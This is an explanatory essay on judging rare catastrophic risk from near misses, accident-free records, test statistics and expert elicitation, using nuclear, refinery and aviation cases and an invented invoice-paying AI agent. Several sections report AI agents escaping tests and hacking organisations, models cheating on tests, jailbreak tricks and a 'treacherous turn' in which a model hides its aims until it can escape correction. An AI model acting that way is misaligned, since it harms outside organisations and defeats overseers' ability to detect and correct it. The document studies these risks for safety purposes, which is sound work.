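Brindle, the invented company whose AI agent pays invoices, can count ordinary frauds, but a disaster that happens once in 20 years is too rare to count. It may still be able to count near misses, which can serve as a surrogate for rare accidents if the two share causes. For example, if the brakes on a company's buses fail briefly on ten journeys, the company has learned something about its risk of a fatal crash, even if no passenger was hurt.

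### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich's book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, estimated from insurance and factory records that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety trainers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have concluded that fewer incidents at the bottom will mean fewer deaths.

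Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because researchers have not found his original data. The ratio also varies. In 1969, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents and found 10 minor injuries for each serious one, whereas Heinrich had found 29.

A more serious objection is that minor injuries outnumber major ones in almost any workplace, whether or not they share causes, so the triangle doesn't show that they do. Suppose a warehouse has 300 slips and 30 forklift near misses a year, with an average of one death per 100,000 slips and one per 1,000 near misses. Non-slip floors that halved the slips would cut total incidents by 45 per cent but expected deaths by only about 5 per cent. Halving the forklift near misses instead would cut expected deaths by about 45 per cent, even though total incidents would fall by only about 5 per cent.

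Heinrich's ratio described accidents of the same kind, but many people later applied it more broadly. Forklift near misses may well predict forklift deaths, but a manager who counts them together with slips, which are much more common, will hardly notice if they double.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel, chaired by James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once.

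Baker and colleagues found that BP mistook a large improvement in its personal-injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". At all five refineries, they found cases of people tolerating serious departures from safe practice. BP also failed to ensure that refineries followed its own rules on time, including those on inspecting equipment and investigating near misses. The injury rate couldn't reveal these problems, because hazards such as corroded pipes don't cause the everyday injuries it counts, such as those from trips.

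The panel's report shows that a company can improve one kind of safety while neglecting another. It doesn't show that better indicators would have prevented the explosion, because the panel did not investigate the cause.

Johnson's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* reports that five years after the explosion, trade associations still cited low injury rates as evidence that refineries were becoming safer. The US Chemical Safety Board later reviewed an industry guideline with four tiers of process-safety indicators, ranging from releases to early warning signs. Only the two tiers closest to harm had standard definitions and rates, so companies could not reliably compare their early warning signs.

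### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each near miss came to core damage, which is severe overheating of the reactor's fuel. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts score an event. If a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, they estimate the probability that the remaining equipment and operators would have failed to protect the core. If a backup generator was broken but nothing else went wrong, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while the generator was broken. An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant"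 precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand.

The highest score on the NRC's list, 0.4, is for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling.

In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an event with a score of only one in a thousand. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The near miss shared causes with the accident, but its lessons had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

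### A worked example

Suppose Brindle most fears that its agent will send a client's entire balance to a fraudster. When a forged request fools the agent, a payment filter and then a manager at the client firm can still stop the payment. Brindle believes that the filter misses 1 in 100 of these requests, and that the manager would approve 1 in 10 of those the filter misses. In one year, 40 forged requests fool the agent, and the filter stops them all. The filter also breaks down for one day, but luckily no forgery fools the agent that day.

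| Event | Number | Chance that each leads to catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged request fools the agent | 40 | 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.001 | 0.040 |
| Filter breaks down for a day | 1 | 40/365 × 1/10 ≈ 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Sum | | | 0.051 |

The fraction 40/365 is roughly the chance that a forgery would have fooled the agent on that day. The sum suggests about one catastrophe every 20 years. If Brindle then adopted a hazard review and, over the next year, only 20 forgeries fooled the agent and the filter never broke down, the sum would fall to 0.02. Brindle would still have to check what else had changed, but it would not have to wait decades for the data.

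The result depends heavily on the assumed strength of the barriers. If managers trust the filter and approve half of what gets past it, the same events add up to about 0.25 expected catastrophes a year, or one every four years.

Brindle can't tell from these events which figure is right. A filter that misses as many as 9 in 100 forgeries could still stop 40 out of 40, and no forgery reached a manager. To find out how managers behave, Brindle could send them harmless forgeries, as in a planted-fault test.

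### How the nuclear scores depend on the model

Real scores can change just as much. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* describes three problems discovered at Davis-Besse in the early 2000s. Corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, debris from a leak could have blocked the supply of recycled cooling water, and the debris could also have disabled emergency pumps. The problems scored 400, 30 and 3 in a million individually, but 6,000 in a million together, about 14 times the sum of the separate scores. The combined score was higher because a leak through the lid would have required the equipment that the debris could have disabled.

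After a power fault at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois in 2012, analysts first estimated the probability of core damage at 7 in a million. Inspectors then found that the fault had left safety equipment without adequate power for eight minutes. The estimate rose to 100 in a million because the analysts now knew more about which barriers had failed.

A model can also leave out a hazard. Most of the NRC's plant models still don't include fires or floods that start inside the plant, even though the event with the highest score on the NRC's list was a fire. Analysts have to assess these hazards separately, often without a precise figure.

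### What the scores show about safety measures

NRC (1998) describes a yearly index that adds up the precursors' scores. Researchers can also use precursors to estimate how often to expect core damage. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports estimates of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–79 and 0.16 for 1980–81, a fall of 93 per cent. Precursors had become less dangerous, though not rarer. Sattison credits more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. At the time, plants were making changes that regulators had demanded after Three Mile Island.

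Analysts selected events in the same way for both periods, so this is one of the programme's fairer comparisons. But part of the fall could be regression to the mean. Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California make up nearly three-quarters of the combined score of all significant precursors from 1973 to 1979. A period without two such events would look much safer even if the underlying risk had not changed. The NRC later changed its models and selection criteria so often that Sattison advises against using the reports to judge overall trends.

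*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The report finds no significant upward trend and takes this as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. But there might have been no upward trend under weaker oversight either, and when two events make up most of the total, even a large change in risk could go undetected.

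The counts are more useful for finding particular weaknesses, which engineers can act on without knowing the overall risk. Hunter notes that 16 precursors in three years involved failures of emergency diesel generators, equalling the highest number in the programme's history.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Some, such as the one at Hugging Face, were accidents in their own right, but they can also be treated as near misses for much worse accidents.

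ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes the three incidents that Anthropic found in its first search of test transcripts. The models were connected to the internet by mistake, and their instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Older models continued after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest model stopped. None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusion.

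An analyst could describe these incidents in terms of barriers. The test's isolation failed, as did the organisations' defences and intrusion detection. Another barrier, self-restraint, held only in the newest model. The barriers were not independent, because the false instructions that accompanied the faulty isolation also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk that they all fail.

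*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further incidents on a single day in August. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). These ranged widely in severity and included failed attempts to get past safeguards. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

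Like other incident counts, this total isn't a rate, and the companies designed some of the tests to provoke misbehaviour. There are also no agreed scores for how likely each incident was to lead to catastrophe. For 10,000 incidents, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.01 if each incident had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one, and 10 if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The NRC has two advantages that AI regulators lack. The law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", partly because the NRC has inspectors permanently on site. Analysts also have long records of how equipment and operators perform. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains that the NRC's software uses these records to estimate the reliability of the remaining barriers.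 AI developers replace their models too often to accumulate similar records. The Future Society recommends compulsory reporting of severe AI incidents but voluntary reporting of near misses, so the number of near misses counted would depend on each company's willingness to report them.

Developers could sort incidents by how many barriers failed and divide the count in each group by the number of comparable runs. A fall in the rate of incidents in which three barriers failed would be better evidence of improvement than a fall in the total rate, which might only mean there were fewer trivial incidents.

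Mills reports that some OpenAI staff regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off because the testing was unusual and controls have since improved. Other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. An unusual trigger offers little reassurance if the barriers that failed also protect against other triggers. The Browns Ferry fire had an unusual cause, a candle used to look for a leak, but any fire in the same place could have destroyed the same cables.

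### Catastrophes that might come without warning

Many AI catastrophes would probably be preceded by near misses or small failures. Criminals who use AI to attack a water company are likely to fail a few times first, and an agent that pursues its task too stubbornly will probably damage small systems before it damages a large one.

A system that behaved well until it caused a decisive failure might give no warning through near misses or small failures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A model whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to cooperate while they could still retrain it or shut it down, and would act on those aims only once it expected to succeed. Until then, its record would look the same as a safe model's, so developers could not use a count of zero near misses to distinguish the two.

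Training could make near misses a less reliable predictor of large failures. If developers correct every small failure they see, they may remove the underlying fault, or they may teach the model to misbehave only when it expects nobody to notice, and they would see fewer near misses in both cases.

There are also good reasons to expect some warning. A model would have to judge its chances of success correctly every time, across millions of runs, to give none. Developers build many versions of differing ability, and a weaker version with similar aims might act too soon and fail. A model's aims might also show in its internal workings, as the planted objective did for three of the four teams in Anthropic's audit exercise.

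But a warning is useful only if someone notices it in time. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models was using an internal message board to cheat on tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). If models improve quickly, there may be little time between a version that fails at something harmful and one that succeeds. The Future Society warns that for the most serious incidents, detecting a problem and then responding may not be enough, no matter how fast the detection is.

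According to ABC News, Anthropic reported no sign that the models in its 2026 incidents were pursuing goals of their own. The incidents are therefore better predictors of accidents caused by poor isolation and excessive persistence than of deliberate betrayal. A developer that cited a fall in such incidents as evidence against betrayal would be making BP's mistake of judging one hazard by the record of another.

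Researchers could study this by training small models to wait for a decisive opportunity to misbehave in a simulated environment, then recording how often their behavior reveals this beforehand. If it usually did, and did so about as often in more capable models, a low near-miss count would be more reassuring. If it did so less often in more capable models, developers would have to rely on other evidence for the models that worry them most.

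## Why accident-free experience says little about rare catastrophes

A company whose AI systems have never caused a catastrophe may cite that record as evidence that its safety process works. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the company would have had catastrophes without the process. If it would have had one per century on average, it would probably go ten years without one whether or not the process works.

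### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability p of causing an accident, and no use affects another. The probability of n uses without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dangerous system can have a clean run by luck, so statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

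For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident probability at about 3/n after n uses without an accident. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small. For example, in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a fault detector on 20 components of a simulated system and got no false alarms. They reported an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate, while the rule of three gives 15 per cent.

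Suppose Brindle, the invented company whose AI agent pays invoices, handles 6 million tasks in a year and never loses a client's entire balance. The upper bound on the rate of such losses is 3 in 6 million, or one per 2 million tasks. If Brindle handles another 6 million tasks next year, it can't rule out an average of three such losses. An accident-free record of any length can't rule out an average of about three accidents in an equal amount of future use.

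Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million, roughly twice what Waymo's cars had driven by mid-2026.

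Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list exchange with Lorenzo Strigini, the software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow a vehicle on the roads in large numbers, which has to be decided before a large fleet has produced any data. Most types of airliner have low accident rates, but a regulator has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions. An AI developer faces the same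 difficulty before a release. Giving the system to more people produces data faster, but it also exposes more people to the system's faults.

### What a comparison needs

The rule of three gives an upper limit on R₁, the accident rate with the process. Researchers also need R₀, the rate without it, to tell whether the process reduces accidents.

Suppose a process halves the accident rate, and researchers follow two equally large groups of companies, one with the process and one without. Call the expected number of accidents in the untreated group A, so the other group expects A/2. The actual counts will vary by chance. If accidents occur independently, the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half, unless the count is very small. The difference between the two square roots then has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. To have an 80 per cent chance of a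 significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true difference must be 2.8 times as large as this:

√A − √(A/2) = 2.8 × 0.71, so A ≈ 46.

The simpler formula used earlier for Waymo's crashes gives 47 expected catastrophes instead of 46. If companies without the process have one catastrophe per 100 company-years, the study would need 4,600 company-years in each group. With three companies in each group, it would last about 1,500 years, and about 69 catastrophes would occur across both groups.

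Smaller effects take much more data to detect. A 20 per cent reduction would require about 350 expected accidents in the untreated group, or 35,000 company-years. Even a 90 per cent reduction would require roughly 1,000 company-years per group.

If researchers already know R₀, they don't need the untreated group. Studies of driverless cars can omit it because Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and the death rate with human drivers is well established. Even so, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports a RAND estimate that showing a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for AI catastrophes.

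### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

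Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long engineers would have to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails:

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
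| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are for a single failure, which is too few to estimate a rate.

Even if engineers fix each bug they find, the projected improvement can be too slow to be practical. Butler and Finelli projected the trend in data from an experimental program and found that engineers would need to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

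Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a program acts on one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure shrinks to 16 days. AI developers have some of this advantage, since they can simulate a rare emergency thousands of times in a day. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

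Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also gives a simple formula for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent. An engineer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million must have almost believed this before the test.

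### How much a clean test is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose six companies adopt a process and have no catastrophe in ten years, which makes 60 company-years. If the process is useless and each company's annual risk is 1 per cent, the chance of this record is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent. If the process halves the risk, the chance is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74 per cent. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should raise the chance that the process halves the risk from 50 to 57 per cent.

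Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, made the same calculation for AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur compared a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 with one that does so half as often. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer has a likelihood ratio of

(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

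This would lower the probability of the more dangerous model from 50 to 44 per cent. The more dangerous model would get a perfect score 59 per cent of the time.

The same benchmark is much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. Kaur gives a formula for how many clean prompts a developer needs:

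n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

Here p is the higher harm rate, r is the lower rate as a fraction of p, and τ is the likelihood ratio the developer wants to reach. Suppose the safer model causes harm half as often as the more dangerous one (r = 0.5). To halve the odds that the model is the more dangerous one (τ = 0.5), the developer needs about 1,400 prompts without harm if p is 1 in 1,000, and about 140,000 if p is 1 in 100,000.

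If the developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, the boundary is a harm rate of about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, even a perfect score can't halve the odds. The boundary is higher for anyone who needs stronger evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs the odds to shift a hundredfold, which takes about 9,200 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,000 for 1 in 10,000.

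These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many rewordings of the same request. If prompts come in families of ten and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. A clean score also applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur found that the prompts in two benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries.

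A developer can learn more from tests that separate dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply. Suppose a red team can get harmful answers from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails with a new model, the likelihood ratio for dangerous versus acceptable is (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.11. The developer would need about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 to get equally strong evidence.

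A red team's failure is weak evidence that a model is acceptable if the team succeeds almost as often with acceptable models as with dangerous ones. If it succeeds with 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third. If an expert tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, this counts as one trial, not 100.

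To learn how often a red team detects dangerous models, a developer has to test the team on models known to be dangerous, as in a planted-fault test. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the red team's success rate. Even a measured rate would overstate the team's chance of success with a new model that recognises the test and hides what it can do.

### Adding evidence about the process

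Careful development could give grounds for confidence that testing can't. Rushby and colleagues propose a way to include it. Let P be the probability that the software has no fault capable of causing the accident in question, and let q be the probability of failure per use if it does have one. Then

probability of surviving n uses = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000:

| Number of uses | Survival if P = 0 | Survival if P = 0.9 |
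|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 93.7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0% | 90.0% |

Software without a fault doesn't fail however long it runs, so the chance of survival never drops below 90 per cent.

Clean experience adds to this confidence even if nobody knows q. Suppose P is 0.9 and the software has completed 10,000 uses without failing. A very large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a very small q would be unlikely to cause one soon. Even with the least favourable value, which lies in between, the chance of another 10,000 clean uses is 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the formula for someone who knows nothing else. The chance of 100,000 more clean uses is at least 93 per cent.

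Rushby and colleagues think this is how certification of airliners works in practice. Test flights can support a prediction for a small fleet over its first six months, though not for the whole life of a type of aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. An AI developer that releases a system in stages could reason the same way if it can justify the value of P.

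What could justify 0.9? One possible source is the past record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Eight successes in eight past projects give an estimated 0.9 probability that the next project will succeed, and 98 out of 98 would give 0.99. But a project succeeds only if its software meets the extreme reliability requirement, which nobody can confirm until the software has been in service for a very long time. The estimate also applies only if the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

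Rushby and colleagues suggest two other sources, though they acknowledge that both have weaknesses. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail from a particular kind of fault. They could also count how many such systems have been in use without failing that way.

A value of 0.9 may be reasonable for some AI safeguards. Brindle's software for blocking payments to unverified accounts might be a few hundred lines long, and engineers could check every path through it. That figure would be much harder to defend for the model itself. Kaur cites attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in a role play. If P is close to 0, the developer has to show that q is tiny, which again takes a huge number of tests.

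The reasoning can also be circular. If Brindle assumes that P is 0.9 because it held a hazard review, it has already assumed that the review works.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so many numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 90 per cent chance that the software has no dangerous fault. The assessor then calculates with the full set of probabilities that, among all those consistent with these beliefs, is least favourable to the claim. The 97 per cent above was calculated this way, using the worst possible value of q.

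The result is conservative only for the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the least favourable assumptions for one claim, such as surviving the next 1,000 uses, may differ from those for another, such as a limit on the failure rate. The method also can't correct a stated belief that is too optimistic.

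Many assessments assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make conclusions extremely optimistic. Suppose a system is equally likely to be dangerous, failing 1 test in 100, or acceptable, failing 1 in 100,000. The evaluator thinks the tests are probably independent but sees a 5 per cent chance that they amount to one test repeated.

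After 10,000 clean tests, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that the system is acceptable. After a million clean tests, that confidence falls back to about 50 per cent. Even an acceptable system should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, so a perfect score suggests that the tests were all the same and amount to a single test.

Salako and Zhao (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Unless assessors have enough confidence in a system before testing, a long run of good results eventually lowers their confidence, and a record with some failures can be more reassuring than a perfect one.

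### The objection to software failure statistics

Some engineers reject these calculations altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software doesn't have a constant probability of failure the way a coin has a constant probability of landing heads. A program that counts its own uses might work 65,535 times and fail the next time, when the counter runs out of space. A program that mishandles leap years could start on 1 March 2016, run without failure for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February 2020.

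Daniels and Tudor add that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a million hours. A million short conversations would similarly reveal little about an AI agent that works for weeks and keeps notes on its work. Daniels and Tudor also insist that any change to the software restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

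If they are right, an accident-free record is even weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. Strigini accepts that the assumptions behind such calculations are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

Daniels and Tudor would rely more on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software against its specification. Tudor's company makes tools for this. Proof can't show that the specification is safe, as the 737 MAX crashes demonstrated. Daniels and Tudor also cite the safety record, nearly 30 years long, of flight software written under DO-178B and its successor. This is an argument from accident-free experience, so it too depends on how much such experience proves.

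Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that disagreements about which practices give better assurance are disagreements about how often approved systems will fail, so engineers need probabilities to settle them. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case but doubts that doing so is practical in every such case. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the statistics might suit a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs.

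### Why AI makes the problem harder

AI developers change their systems often. If Brindle adopts a new model every four months, it runs only 2 million tasks on each one. If none of them causes a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 3 in 2 million tasks, or nine a year at Brindle's current volume. Experience with the old model is relevant only to the extent that the new one behaves like it, and a newly trained model can differ in ways nobody has identified.

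Copies of a model also share its faults. If a fraudster finds a message that fools Brindle's agent, the same message may work at all 3,000 of Brindle's clients in one afternoon. Suppose such an attack succeeds once in 20 years on average and hits 100 clients each time. That averages five losses a year, but about 95 per cent of years have none. A year without losses at 3,000 clients is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if each client's risk were independent.

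People also change how they use a system. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because engineers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, even though the new rocket flew differently. Brindle's clients may start to trust the agent with larger payments, and fraudsters will look for tricks it hasn't yet learned to resist.

### What could make experience more informative

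Developers can learn something about rare failures before any occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they tried more prompts, and they used this trend to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

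Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful output, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million will have a 1 in 100 chance. Yet the first 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful outputs. The forecast depends on future prompts coming from the same mix as the tested ones. It would also miss a model that behaves differently once it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

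In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that tests could never have established how reliable airliners are. Manufacturers instead earned trust slowly, by changing designs in small steps so that the long service records of earlier aircraft, and the lessons from investigating their crashes, still applied to new ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same approach but warn that it works less well for software. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make the software worse as better.

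An AI developer could follow aviation's example by keeping one model in service for years in high-stakes work and changing it as little as possible. Customers would have to do without newer, more capable models. The approach also relies on learning from accidents, which would be unacceptable if a single accident could be catastrophic.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be almost perfect. At the time of their 1993 paper, British nuclear guidelines didn't let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection.

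Suppose Brindle's agent obeys 1 forged request in 10,000, and a separate payment block misses 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a forgery gets past both once in 100 million attempts. By the rule of three, Brindle could support each 1-in-10,000 rate with about 30,000 clean tests, but testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million. Brindle would still need evidence that the agent and the block fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

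## Asking experts how much a process reduces risk

When catastrophes are too rare to count, a company can ask people who understand the system how likely one is with the safety process and without it. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine their estimates of R₀, the accident rate without the process, and R₁, the rate with it. These estimates are opinions, so their usefulness depends on how well experts judge such risks.

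### How an elicitation works

Suppose Brindle wants to know how much its hazard review reduces the risk of a catastrophic fraud through its invoice-paying agent. The organisers first define the event, for example as at least one client losing its entire balance through the agent during 2027. They also have to define what "without the review" means. Otherwise, one expert might imagine engineers releasing new versions with no checks, while another assumes that they would still check informally. The first expert would credit the review with a much larger effect.

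Each expert then privately estimates the probability with and without the review:

| Expert | Without review | With review, first estimate | With review, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Chloe | 20% | 2% | 12% |
| Average | 11.7% | 3.7% | 7% |

When the experts compare their reasons, Chloe says she thought reviewers checked every client's payment settings. Ben, who has attended several reviews, explains that they don't. Chloe revises her estimate, and the panel's estimate of the reduction in risk falls from 69 to 40 per cent. The discussion improved the panel's estimate by correcting a factual mistake, but it would have made the estimate worse if Ben had persuaded Chloe of something false.

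In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduces the pressure to conform or to defer to senior colleagues. The method also removes disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates as a group and revise them. The organisers then combine the revised estimates.

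The order of the questions can affect the answers. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe how people who estimate the death rate for driving a car and then for riding a motorcycle tend to keep the second figure too close to the first. Likewise, an expert who has just said "10 per cent without the review" may stay too close to 10 per cent with it, which would make the review look less effective than it is. But experts may also infer from being asked about a safety measure that it ought to help, and raise their estimates of its effect. If the panel is large enough, Brindle could randomly split it in half, ask each half a different question, and see whether the answers change.

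Averaging helps when experts err in different directions. If the true probability is 10 per cent and two experts say 5 and 20, they are wrong by 7.5 points on average, but the average of their answers is wrong by only 2.5. If they say 20 and 30, the average is wrong by 15 points, which is no better than picking one of their answers at random. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining risk estimates, such as neural networks, are more accurate than a simple average.

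### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, called seed questions. Brindle might ask the experts how many of 500 forged invoices the agent paid in its last test, or how many fraudulent payments a bank will report next month.

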